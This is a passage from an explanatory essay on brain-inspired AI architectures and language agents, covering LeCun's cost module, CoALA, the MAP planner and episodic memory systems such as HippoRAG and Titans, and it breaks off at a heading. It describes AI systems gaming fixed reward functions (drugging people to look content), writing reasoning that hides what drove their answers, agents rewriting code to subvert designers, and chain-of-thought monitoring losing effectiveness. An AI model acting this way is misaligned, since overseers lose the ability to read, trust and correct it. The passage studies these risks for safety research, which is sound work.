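The actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states s₁, s₂, … that would follow, and the cost module scores each of them. The actor adjusts the actions to reduce the total, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …, carries out the first action and starts again.

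LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning", to stop the system's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction. Byrnes quotes this in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A fixed cost prevents the system from learning a new definition of discomfort, but it also preserves any mistake in the original definition.

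Byrnes gives the example of a fixed network that scores scenes by how content people look and sound. A system might get excellent scores by strapping people into beds and keeping them on drugs that make them thank it. The designers would presumably never have included such a scene in the network's training data. The better the actor is at searching for high-scoring plans, the more likely it is to find one that the network scores wrongly.

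An error in the critic, which predicts future cost, can also outweigh a correct intrinsic cost. Suppose one plan has an immediate cost of 2 and a predicted future cost of 1, and another has an immediate cost of 0 and a predicted future cost of 2. The system chooses the second plan because its predicted total is lower, at 2 against 3. If that plan's true future cost is 10, the critic's error has caused a bad choice, even though the fixed intrinsic cost was correct. Critics can easily learn such errors. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that a critic might begin by checking whether the user is about to say something like "great" or "amazing", since praise often accompanies reward. The essay still prefers a system with a separate critic, because researchers then know which component determines its goals.

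The design has two further weak points, both visible in slides from a talk by LeCun (2022). First, the intrinsic cost is a fixed function of the state s, but s is a code that perception learns. If perception continues to learn, the numbers that once represented an injured person may come to represent something else, while the cost module still scores them as before. On Byrnes's account, the brain avoids this because the steering subsystem has its own senses. Engineers could do the same or freeze part of perception, but the fixed goals could then refer only to things that the fixed senses can detect.

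Second, planning is slow, so the system can train a policy to copy its best plans and later follow that policy without planning. A habit formed this way may persist in situations where recalculating the cost would have ruled it out.

Meta AI acknowledged that much of the design was unfinished, including how to train the critic and the configurator. The 2022 proposal specifies where to put goals, but leaves open what they should be and how to make the learned parts follow them.

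### Human flaws and greater capability

A more basic objection is that people make a poor model for safe AI. They fight wars, favour those close to them and are easy to manipulate. Mineault and colleagues accept this and agree that a full copy of the brain's organisation would reproduce its faults. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would not help much either, since the copy might behave differently in new circumstances, as identical twins often do.

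They propose to copy only selected properties, such as the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation. This is a good reply where a property can be separated from the rest, and perception is the most promising case. Cooperation is harder to copy. It depends partly on understanding what other people think and want, which a manipulator also needs. Byrnes's example of sociopaths suggests that a designer could reproduce this understanding without the concern for others. Human cooperation also depends on laws and on no individual being much more powerful than everyone else, and a designer can't copy these conditions from a brain.

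Another objection is that brain-like methods may improve AI systems' capabilities more than their safety. Rao and colleagues, for example, expect their design to plan better, use less energy and continue learning, all of which would make a dangerous system more effective. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, but in their section on cognitive architectures they look forward to systems that are both safer and more capable than today's.

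One reply is that nobody will use a safe design unless it is also capable. Byrnes makes a version of this argument when he warns that a company whose AI had no goals about the future would lose to a less careful competitor. The argument justifies some increase in capability, but it does not show that safety will improve as quickly. Byrnes expects safety to lag, because researchers can build a powerful system by copying the brain's learning subsystem and may leave the social drives until later.

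A more specific answer is to choose research that is useful mainly for safety. Byrnes recommends studying how the brain produces social drives and how to design reward functions, and he gives the second four stars out of five for priority. If he is right that intelligence does not require sympathy, working out how sympathy arises in the brain should do little to make AI more powerful. Modules, world models and episodic memory lack that advantage, because developers have commercial reasons to build them whether or not they improve safety.

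## Language models as parts of a cognitive architecture, 2023 to 2026

Cognitive architectures lost popularity among AI researchers in the decades after Soar. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) give two reasons: the programs worked only where logical statements could describe the situation, and people had to write many rules in advance. Large language models ease both problems. They accept any text and have already learned from the internet much of what programmers would otherwise have to write as rules. Developers soon began building language agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and add memory, tools and control logic. These agents often resembled the older architectures, and Sumers and colleagues proposed using those designs deliberately.

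A language model can replace the if-then rules because it turns a prompt into a longer text, much as a rule turns one set of symbols into another. But anyone can read a rule such as "if the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace", and nobody can read a model's weights that way. If a language agent is easier to inspect than the model inside it, that must be because of the parts around the model: the stored text, the program code and the messages between calls.

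### A shop assistant with four memories

CoALA, a scheme by Sumers and colleagues, divides an agent's memory much as Soar does. One of their examples is an assistant that helps customers of an online shop.

| Memory | Contents | Can the assistant change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The conversation so far and the current goal | Yes |
| Episodic | Each customer's earlier purchases and conversations | Yes |
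| Semantic | The items for sale | No |
| Procedural | The program's code and the language model's weights | No |

The agent's actions are either external or internal. External actions affect the world outside, such as a reply to the customer. Internal actions are retrieval, which copies something from long-term memory into working memory; reasoning, which uses the language model to work on what is already there; and learning, which writes to long-term memory. Suppose a customer asks for running shoes like the last pair, but wider. The assistant might proceed as follows:

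1. The request enters working memory as text.
2. The program retrieves the customer's last purchase from episodic memory, a road shoe in size 9.
3. It puts the request and the purchase into a prompt and calls the language model, which writes "needs a wide road shoe, size 9". The program saves this in working memory.
4. It searches semantic memory and finds three candidates.
5. It calls the model again to judge how well each would suit the customer. One is a trail shoe and scores poorly.
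6. It shows the customer the other two, and the next cycle begins with the reply.
7. When the conversation ends, the program writes a summary to episodic memory.

Steps 2 to 5 are planning, and step 6 carries out the chosen action. Simpler agents skip most of the planning and act on the model's first suggestion.

The right-hand column of the table matters for safety because an assistant that cannot edit the stock list cannot add a made-up shoe to it, although the model could still make one up in its reply. Sumers and colleagues consider changes to procedural memory much riskier than changes to the other long-term memories, because new code can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. Some agents do write code for themselves. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, saves each working program as a skill, and its skill for fighting zombies can call the one for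 making a stone sword. Sumers and colleagues knew of no agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or making decisions.

CoALA is a way to describe and design agents, but the paper does not test whether agents that follow it work better. A study of planning gives more direct evidence.

### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Ida Momennejad and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often planned routes with steps between unconnected rooms. Yet when asked about such a step separately, the models could recognise that it was invalid. They seemed to have the necessary abilities but did not combine them reliably. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad therefore gave each ability to a separate module in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023). According to Momennejad, a version of the work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture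 to improve planning with LLMs*. The figures below come from the preprint.

The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) has six modules. Each is a copy of the language model GPT-4 with its own instructions and usually two or three worked examples. One test was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which numbers replace the disks and lists replace the pegs. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to an empty list or one whose numbers are all smaller. Suppose list A contains 0 and 1, list B contains 2, and the goal is to have 0, 1, 2 in list C. The modules might begin like this:

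1. The Task Decomposer sets a subgoal: get 1 and 2 into list B, so that 0 is free to move.
2. The Actor proposes two moves, 1 to B and 2 to C.
3. The Monitor rejects the first, because B contains a larger number, and explains why. The Actor proposes moving 2 to A instead.
4. The Predictor works out what the lists would look like after each move, and the search continues one move further.
5. The Evaluator estimates how many moves would still be needed for the subgoal. Starting with 2 to C leaves one more, and starting with 2 to A leaves two, so the planner chooses 2 to C.
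6. The Orchestrator checks whether the planner has reached the subgoal. It has not, so the search starts again.

Mondal and colleagues compare the modules to parts of the prefrontal cortex. The Monitor corresponds to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts. The Predictor and Evaluator correspond to the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps predict and value future states. The Task Decomposer and Orchestrator correspond to the anterior prefrontal cortex, which helps divide and coordinate tasks. They name no region for the Actor. The modules resemble these regions only in function, since the same network does all six jobs. Mondal and colleagues say they added the Monitor and Orchestrator to deal with weaknesses of language models.

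The planner was compared with five other ways of using GPT-4. These included a debate between several copies that had no separate jobs, and tree of thoughts, which also searches through possible steps but has fewer modules. All figures in the table are percentages. Mystery Blocksworld is a block-stacking task with arbitrary names for objects and actions.

| Method | Hanoi, 3 disks: solved | Hanoi, 3 disks: illegal moves | Hanoi, 4 disks: solved | Mystery Blocksworld: solved |
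|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 11 | 30 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Worked examples | 46 | 12 | 1 | 7.8 |
| Examples with written reasoning | 42 | 22 | 5 | 10.6 |
| Debate | 25 | 24 | 1 | 7.3 |
| Tree of thoughts | 6 | 14 | 0 | Subset only |
| MAP | 74 | 0 | 24 | 27.4 |

The four-disk puzzles tested whether the planner could solve harder problems than the worked examples it had seen. It solved only a quarter of them but made no illegal moves. This robustness is useful because a planner that fails does less damage if it still follows the rules.

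MAP's gains on other tasks varied. It solved 95% of the problems that required finding a four-step route between rooms, while no other method averaged more than 50%. When the larger reward was moved after the first problem, MAP solved 48%, slightly fewer than the 54% for GPT-4 with worked examples. On 100 unusual questions, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop, it scored 87.7%, compared with 84.7% for written reasoning alone.

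Ablations on the three-disk puzzle suggest that the modules mattered. The planner solved 50% of the puzzles without the Task Decomposer, 32% without the search, and 27% without the Monitor. Removing the Monitor also raised illegal moves from 0 to 31%. Part of the planner's advantage might have come from a strategy that the researchers gave the Task Decomposer, though the best of the simpler methods still solved only 50% when given the same strategy.

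These results give qualified support for separating the jobs. Only the Tower of Hanoi tests used the full design, and the three-disk version had just 24 problems. For the other tasks, the researchers left out one or more parts, sometimes because the search cost too much. The study also used GPT-4 versions from 2023 and early 2024. Many newer models are trained to reason at length before they answer, and the study does not show whether separate modules would still help them.

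MAP needed about 43 calls to the model and 50,000 tokens of input to attempt a three-disk puzzle, while an ordinary prompt needs one call. Looking three moves ahead instead of two raised the input to 90,000 tokens without solving more puzzles. A smaller model could reduce the computation needed. With Llama3-70B in every module, MAP solved 50% of the puzzles, slightly more than GPT-4 did with worked examples.

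### Global Workspace Agents

MAP's modules exchange messages in a fixed pattern. Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, published in April 2026, describes a design in which several copies of a language model share a global workspace. Shang's concern is that two identical agents that reply to each other soon start to agree and repeat themselves. In Global Workspace Agents, each copy has a different role, and they work through a repeating cycle:

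1. **Perceive.** An attention agent reads the recent conversation and any new input, then searches long-term memory for relevant material. The program adds the results to the workspace.
2. **Think.** A generator agent writes several candidate thoughts. A critic agent scores each from −5 to +5 and adds a short comment.
3. **Arbitrate.** A fourth agent picks one candidate. It sees the scores but does not have to choose the highest. It also decides whether to answer now or think further.
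4. **Update.** The winning thought enters short-term memory. If it is time to answer, a response agent puts the thought into words for the user. Otherwise the cycle begins again.

To prevent repetition, the program measures the variety of its thoughts and makes the generator more random when variety is low. It converts the latest thought into a vector and compares it with the centres of several clusters of related thoughts. From the distances it calculates a probability pₖ that the thought belongs to cluster k, and then

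H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

T = T₀ + α exp(−βH)

H is the entropy, which is zero when the thought clearly belongs to one cluster. T is the generator's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. T₀ is the normal temperature, α is the largest possible increase, and β sets how quickly the increase shrinks as entropy rises. For example, if T₀ is 0.7, α is 0.6 and β is 2, a thought halfway between two clusters has an entropy of 0.69 and gives a temperature of 0.85. A thought that belongs to one of them with 99% probability has an entropy of 0.06 and gives a temperature of 1.24.

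As written, the entropy formula depends on how clearly the latest thought fits one cluster, not on how much the thoughts differ from one another. An agent that moved between two quite separate subjects would have low entropy at every step, so the program would treat it as stuck. The program would leave alone an agent that kept repeating a thought halfway between two clusters, because its entropy would be high. In outlining the algorithm, Shang calculates entropy from several recent thoughts, which might solve the problem, but does not explain how to combine them.

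The design also departs from Baars's theory. One generator produces all the candidates, so specialists do not compete to put their own findings in the workspace. Shang describes agents that respond to a broadcast whenever it concerns their speciality, but the published algorithm calls them in a fixed order.

The paper contains the design, the equations, the instructions for each agent and a link to the code, but it reports no experiments. Shang did not compare the system with a single model or with other groups of agents, test it on any benchmark, or measure whether the temperature rule prevents repetition. There is therefore no evidence yet for the claim that the design is robust.

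### What language agents kept from the older designs

The July 2026 review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* compares ten older architectures with fifty entries on modern agent software and research. It compares them by what information each mechanism uses, what triggers it, what it changes and whether the outcome affects later behaviour. A component labelled "memory" or "planner" therefore does not necessarily mean that a program has inherited a mechanism from an older architecture. The table gives six of the review's comparisons.

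| Older architecture | What modern systems do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Learn from results what to store, retrieve and discard | One rule that links how easily a memory comes up, how long retrieval takes and how useful the resulting action is |
| Soar | Classify errors, go back to an earlier state and learn from failures | One system that opens a protected subproblem, solves it and saves the solution with the conditions under which it is valid |
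| LIDA | Select and broadcast the contents of a small workspace, or learn which agents should take part | Learning from results which contents deserve a place in the workspace |
| BDI (belief–desire–intention), which commits to a plan until it has a reason to reconsider | Keep explicit beliefs, goals and plans | General rules for when to continue, suspend or abandon a plan |
| MIDCA, which monitors its own reasoning | Improve their methods between trials | Switching to a different method partway through a task |
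| ICARUS, which builds skills out of simpler skills | Choose skills, check each step, repair failures and plan again if repair fails | Evidence that this works across many kinds of task |

Memory, error recovery and reusable skills have carried over well from earlier cognitive architectures to language agents, often because developers found similar solutions on their own, but the connections between these mechanisms have carried over less well. In Soar, the same impasse defines the problem, contains the search for a solution and produces the new rule. In a language agent, separate components may handle these steps, and the one that saves the lesson may lack the information needed to determine when it applies.

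The ratings are provisional because one person assigned them and nobody has independently checked them. Each rating reflects the most advanced example found for that mechanism, not a typical agent. The review does not claim that adding the missing connections would improve performance, but proposes experiments to test whether it would.

One of its explanations for the gaps bears directly on safety. In the older architectures, fixed rules determine what a stored plan does, but a language agent often stores its plan as ordinary sentences, whose effect depends on how the model interprets them in a later call. Unless the program makes the agent consult the plan, the agent can also write a sensible plan and then do something else.

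### Plans that people can read

Some writers on AI safety think the main advantage of language agents is that they plan in ordinary language. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued this in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). An agent trained with rewards can fail at outer or inner alignment, the two problems that Byrnes describes, and its designers cannot easily read its goal from its weights. The designer of a language agent can write the goal as a sentence, and the agent's beliefs and plans are sentences too. If the shop assistant kept offering expensive shoes, its owner could find and delete a note in its memory that the customer likes luxury brands.

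Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on AI alignment, made a similar argument in *Capabilities and Alignment of LLM Cognitive Architectures* (2023). He also proposed using separate model calls to review an agent's plans before it acts.

Stored text is likely to matter because a language model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever the agent carries forward has to be in its memory, usually as text. MAP also offers some practical support. When Mondal and colleagues examined the records of six failed Hanoi puzzles, they traced every failure to the Task Decomposer, the Actor or the Evaluator, and found no mistakes by the other three modules. The Monitor, which reviews each move much as Herd suggested, removed the illegal moves. But the puzzle's rules are short and exact. A reviewer would find it much harder to judge whether a business plan is fair to customers, and one that runs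 on the same model as the planner might miss the same problems.

Writing the goal as a sentence does not determine how the model will understand it either. Shang, for example, inserts a fixed description of the agent's character into every cycle, including an instruction to be honest rather than agreeable. If training has made the model prone to flattery, that tendency may affect every call despite the instruction. Shang also instructs the response agent not to explain its reasoning, so an operator could read the record of thoughts but the user would see only the answer.

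The larger difficulty is that a model's written reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues included hints in their questions. When a model used a hint, it usually did not mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

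Unfaithful reasoning also makes an agent harder to correct, because if its answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, correcting that reasoning won't correct its behaviour. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether shortening models' reasoning or adding mistakes to it changed their answers. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. More capable models were less faithful on most of the tasks.

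A model's written reasoning can still be useful to a supervisor without being fully faithful. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect behaviour that matters, such as an attempt to cheat on a test. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that models often need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, because the text serves as their working memory. They recommended monitoring this reasoning but warned that changes in training could remove the opportunity to do so.

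In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought (the written reasoning) of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This is one company's assessment of one model, and the reasoning may still be useful for monitoring. But it is evidence against the assumption that reasoning will stay readable as models improve.

The report concerns reasoning within a model, while the 2023 argument was mainly about text that an agent stores between calls. That difference is less reassuring than it once was, because a newer model can do much more of the planning inside a single call, so fewer of its decisions have to appear in the agent's memory. MAP, by contrast, needed dozens of short calls to solve a small puzzle, and each left a message that a person could check.

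## Episodic memory for language models, 2024 to 2026

An ordinary language model has no lasting memory for events that happen after its training. Developers could train it further on records of those events, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. Editing single facts in the weights takes less computation, but *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an edit usually has little effect on related facts that should change with it. For example, after an edit that updates the name of a company's chief executive, the model might still name the old one when asked who signs the annual report.

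Longer context windows help up to a point, but the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) doubts that longer windows will be enough, because an agent might work for decades and would have to reprocess its whole history at every step.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. Researchers have also borrowed ideas from the brain to store memory in three different places. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) keeps it outside the model, as a network of linked facts. *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024) introduces EM-LLM, which keeps it inside the model's attention layers. *Titans* (Behrouz,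 Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) keeps it in the weights of a small network, which keep changing while people use the model. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends this idea to several sets of weights that change at different speeds.

| System | Where the memory sits | What triggers a write | How recall works | Does anything reach the slow weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG | Text and a graph of facts, outside the model | A new document | A search through the graph, starting from names in the question | No |
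| EM-LLM | Saved attention keys and values | Every token, with surprise marking where events begin | Events similar to the current text, plus their neighbours | No |
| Titans | The weights of a small memory network | Every token, more strongly if it is surprising | The network computes an answer to a query | No |
| Nested Learning | Blocks of weights with different update speeds | The end of each block's update interval | The model runs the blocks as ordinary layers | Partly, since the slower blocks also change |

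### HippoRAG on a two-step question

Ordinary RAG converts each passage into a vector separately, so retrieval can fail when an answer depends on two passages. For example, finding the district where the footballer Alhandra was born, one of the test questions, requires one passage that gives his birthplace as Vila Franca de Xira and another that places that town in Lisbon District. The second passage never mentions him, so it has little in common with the question. The standard retriever ColBERTv2 found the passage about Alhandra, but the next two it returned were irrelevant.

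HippoRAG is modelled on a theory from 1986, in which the neocortex stores the content of memories and the hippocampus stores an index that links them. A language model plays the part of the neocortex and a graph serves as the index. The program handles the question as follows:

1. In advance, the language model reads every passage and extracts facts of three parts, such as "Alhandra – born in – Vila Franca de Xira". Each phrase becomes a node in the graph, and each fact becomes a link.
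2. A second model adds links between phrases that mean nearly the same thing.
3. When the question arrives, the language model picks out the names in it, here "Alhandra", and the program finds the matching node.
4. An algorithm called personalised PageRank spreads probability from that node to the nodes around it.
5. The program scores each passage by adding up the probabilities of the phrases it contains, and puts the best passages into the prompt.

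Personalised PageRank can be pictured as a walk through the graph. The walker starts at Alhandra. At every step there is a 50% chance of returning to the start, and otherwise the walker follows a random link. A node's probability is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

p = ½s + ½Wp

Here p lists the probabilities of all the nodes, s puts all the probability on the starting node, and W divides each node's probability equally among its neighbours.

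A simplified graph has four nodes in a line: footballer, Alhandra, Vila Franca de Xira and Lisbon District. The equation gives them probabilities of 0.16, 0.62, 0.18 and 0.04. The passage about Alhandra contains the first three phrases and scores 0.96. The passage about Vila Franca de Xira contains the last two and scores 0.22. A passage about Kannur District in India shares the word "district" with the question but scores 0 because no link connects it to Alhandra. The program therefore finds both relevant passages in a single search. In one of the real tests, the graph had about 92,000 nodes from 11,656 passages.

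The connection to the hippocampus may go beyond the name. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) relates Personalized PageRank to a code that some neuroscientists attribute to the hippocampus, in which the brain represents a place by the places likely to come next. The algorithm is also simple enough that neurons could plausibly carry it out. These points make it a reasonable model of recall, but they do not show that people search their memories this way.

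Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the share of passages needed for an answer that appeared in the top five results. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that mostly link named people and places, HippoRAG found 89.1% and ColBERTv2 found 68.2%. The gain was much smaller on the harder MuSiQue questions (51.9% against 49.2%), and HippoRAG did slightly worse on HotpotQA (77.7% against 79.3%). When the researchers used only the nodes named in the question instead of running PageRank, the average over the three sets fell from 72.9% to 56.2%, so much of the performance came from spreading through the graph. HippoRAG also roughly matched a method that alternates between searching and reasoning, at less than a tenth of the cost per search.

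### HippoRAG 2 against a stronger retriever

The first version of HippoRAG relied too heavily on names in the question and ignored much of the rest. HippoRAG 2 makes three changes. It adds a node for each passage, linked to the phrases in it, so that the search can pass through whole passages as well as isolated concepts. It compares the whole question with the stored facts, and it uses a language model to discard facts that look irrelevant before the search begins.

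For the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?", an ordinary retriever ranked the passage about Hort first, followed by passages about Horton Park and Hertfordshire, presumably because those names resemble his. HippoRAG 2 matched the question to the fact that Hort was born in Montebello and ranked a passage about Montebello third, though Horton Park still came second.

The table gives F1 scores for the final answers, which the same language model wrote each time from the retrieved passages. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. NV-Embed-v2 was the best ordinary retriever in the study.

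| Questions | What they require | NV-Embed-v2 | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | A single fact | 61.9 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | A single fact | 55.7 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| MuSiQue | Linking passages | 45.7 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2Wiki | Linking passages | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | Linking passages | 75.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | Linking passages | 9.8 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
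| NarrativeQA | Understanding a long story | 25.7 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| Average over all questions | | 57.0 | 53.1 | 59.8 |

The original HippoRAG scored lower on average than NV-Embed-v2, so part of its success in 2024 came from being compared with weaker systems. HippoRAG 2 scored higher than NV-Embed-v2 on every dataset, but nearly two thirds of its average gain came from 2Wiki. On four of the other six datasets, the gain was under 1.5 points. The brain-inspired graph seems to help with the problem it was designed for, linking facts across documents, without harming simpler recall.

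The developers ran these comparisons themselves, on collections of at most about 23,000 passages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not shown that the graph would still work at a much larger size. Other researchers have taken up the approach. *CodaRAG* (2026), for example, describes another retrieval method inspired by complementary learning systems.

The questions used to test HippoRAG are also about general knowledge. Few depend on when events happened or in what order, as "What did we decide last Tuesday?" would. In this respect, HippoRAG is closer to semantic memory than to episodic memory, despite its name.

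### Surprise and the edges of events

People tend to divide continuous experience into events, such as arriving at a restaurant and then ordering, and psychologists think they often place the boundary where their predictions fail. EM-LLM applies this idea to text. A language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its surprise at the actual token costs nothing extra to calculate. A token marks a possible boundary when

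−log P(token | earlier tokens) > μ + γσ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of surprise over recent text, and γ sets how unusual a token must be. If μ is 2, σ is 1 and γ is 1, the threshold is 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The last word of "She put the kettle on the stove" would probably not reach it, but the first unexpected word of a new scene might. Because the threshold depends on recent text, a difficult passage full of rare words does not produce a boundary at every word.

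The program then compares the tokens' attention keys and moves each boundary so that keys within an event are similar to one another and different from those outside it.

Recall requires no further training and adds two groups of events to the current context. The first contains events whose most representative tokens match what the model is now processing. The second contains events that came just before or after those. This imitates human memory, since people who recall one item from a list are likely to recall its neighbours next. Each layer of the model searches separately, so different layers can retrieve different events.

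Fountas and colleagues compared EM-LLM with InfLLM, a similar method that cuts text into fixed-size blocks. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long texts, EM-LLM improved on InfLLM's average score for all five models they tried, but the gains were small. One model's average rose from 41.9 to 43.7, and the other four gained less than one point each. They reported the best EM-LLM variant for each model, so chance could account for some of the smallest gains. The largest improvement was on the retrieval tasks, where one model's score rose from 64 to 84.1.

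The advantage over ordinary RAG was greater. With a small Llama model, EM-LLM scored 30.5% higher than NV-Embed-v2 on LongBench and 11.5% higher on another set of long-text tasks. It also retrieved a hidden password from more than five million tokens without error. The length is impressive, but this kind of recall is easy because a password stands out from the surrounding text.

In transcripts of three podcasts, the surprise-based boundaries fell closer than fixed or random ones to the boundaries that human listeners had marked. The sample is small, but earlier studies had found the same link between surprise and human event boundaries.

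### Titans, a memory that learns during use

EM-LLM saves past tokens almost unchanged, so its store grows with the text. Titans compresses the past into a memory network of fixed size. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, as in attention, and the memory network M learns to produce the value when given the key. Its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The network treats the slope of this error, ∇ℓ, as its measure of surprise. If it already answers the key correctly, the slope is zero and the token teaches it nothing. The full update for token t is

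Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

In the first line, θ sets the weight of the current surprise and η sets how much of the previous update carries over. In the second, α sets how much of its earlier contents the network forgets, from none at 0 to all at 1. The model learns during training to set all three from the current token.

Suppose the memory has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and answers a key k with wk. Let θ, η and α be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1, and suppose the text pairs the key 1 with the value 1 twice. At the first pairing, the slope is −2, so S is 0.5 and w becomes 0.5. At the second, the slope is −1 because the memory is already half right. S is again 0.5, including 0.25 carried over from the first pairing, and w becomes 0.95. To recall the value, the model runs the network on the key without updating w and gets 0.95, close to the correct value of 1.

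Behrouz and colleagues compare the carried-over term to the way a shocking moment makes people remember what happened just afterwards. The comparison is loose, because the term repeats the correction for the earlier token, and a later token still affects the memory only through its own surprise. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, addresses this problem by measuring surprise over a stretch of text, so that the memory learns the tokens in that stretch together.

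The best-known version of Titans divides a text into segments. For each segment, it retrieves related material from the memory network, places that material beside the segment, and selects what to use through ordinary attention. A few other vectors, fixed after training, hold general knowledge of the task.

Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans models with 170 million to 760 million parameters and compared them with transformers and several recurrent networks. They report that Titans outperformed all the recurrent networks, as well as transformers with the same size context window. It was competitive with transformers whose context window held the whole text, and could find a hidden item in more than two million tokens.

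The results warrant caution because the models were tiny by 2025 standards and the researchers did not publish their code with the paper. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, says that the missing code and several unclear design choices made the results difficult to reproduce.

Titans also does not consolidate what it learns. It can follow a very long text, but *ATLAS* explains that this kind of learning typically does not carry over to a new text once the program clears the memory. *ATLAS* therefore prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training".

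### Several speeds of learning

The theory of complementary learning systems describes two speeds of learning, fast in the hippocampus and slow in the neocortex. *Nested Learning* treats a model as many connected learning processes and proposes a "continuum memory system" with a range of speeds. This memory consists of blocks of weights, each of which updates after a set number of tokens.

For example, a model might have three blocks that update every 16, 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, they would change 6,250 times, 100 times and once. The first could track the subject of the current paragraph and the second the plot of a chapter. The third would change only in response to patterns that persist through a whole book. New information mostly overwrites the fast block, so what the slow blocks store is less likely to be lost.

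This is closer to consolidation than anything in Titans, because lasting patterns can reach weights that change slowly. But a slow block learns only from what arrived during its latest interval, whereas the hippocampus also replays older events. A long run of one-sided experience could therefore still distort the block.

*Nested Learning* compares this memory with the ordinary layers it replaces, varies the number of update speeds in tests of recall from long texts, and compares a complete model called Hope with transformers and recurrent networks. These experiments test capability. For safety, it would be more useful to run an experiment for months and check whether the model still behaved as developers had approved after the updates.

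A memory that modifies itself must also remain stable, since each update affects the next. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the same principle to images, limits the size of each update and proves that the resulting updates cannot amplify disturbances in the memory.

### What Rao and colleagues recommended

Rao and colleagues also recommended dividing the flat context window into events and keeping separate fast and slow records of the context, besides surprise-driven writing and offline replay. Current models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long window, and they took this as a sign that the window lacks such organisation.

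Researchers have built most of the storage side of this plan. EM-LLM finds event boundaries, and *Nested Learning* describes a model with fast and slow memories. They have only partly built surprise-driven writing. Titans gives surprising tokens more influence, but it doesn't keep a separate record of each episode. EM-LLM keeps separate episodes, but it saves all of them and uses surprise only to decide where they begin and end. HippoRAG doesn't use surprise, so it indexes surprising and unsurprising documents the same way.

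While offline, none of these systems replays stored episodes to train the model's main weights or recombines them into new episodes. They can recall a case they have seen, but they don't gradually turn repeated cases into general knowledge or skill. In the original theory, this conversion was the main purpose of the hippocampus.

### Auditing, correcting and deleting memories

Whether a memory makes a system safer depends heavily on where it is stored. An example in the HippoRAG paper shows the advantage of an external store. According to the passage on Vila Franca de Xira, French followers of Portugal's first king, Afonso Henriques, are said to have founded the town around 1200. From this the language model extracted the claim that Afonso Henriques "was Portugal's first king in 1200", which attaches the date to the wrong event. The system made this error without being attacked, while writing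 the memory, but an auditor can compare the stored claim with the passage and correct it. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues could trace most of HippoRAG's errors to such extraction steps because each step left readable output.

If Titans learned the same mistake, it would be stored as small changes to many weights, mixed with changes from thousands of other tokens. An auditor could question the model about Portuguese kings, but would first have to guess that the topic needed checking.

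Deletion follows a similar pattern. An operator can remove a passage from HippoRAG along with the facts extracted from it. In EM-LLM, an operator could discard the vectors for one event, but the vectors for later tokens may carry traces of it, because the model used the event when computing them. Titans can clear its whole memory but has no procedure for removing one episode. DeChant notes that existing methods for removing information from trained weights are unreliable, and that people can sometimes recover information that seemed to be gone.

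Even fully deleting a fact from an external store may not remove the model's knowledge of it. In the tests of HippoRAG 2, the language model averaged 59.8 with retrieved passages and 38.4 without them, so its weights already held many of the answers. DeChant argues that an agent's own history is different. Facts about the world are in the training data and on the internet, but a record of what an agent did may exist only in its memory, which makes it the easiest kind of information to withhold from the agent.

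### DeChant's case for caution

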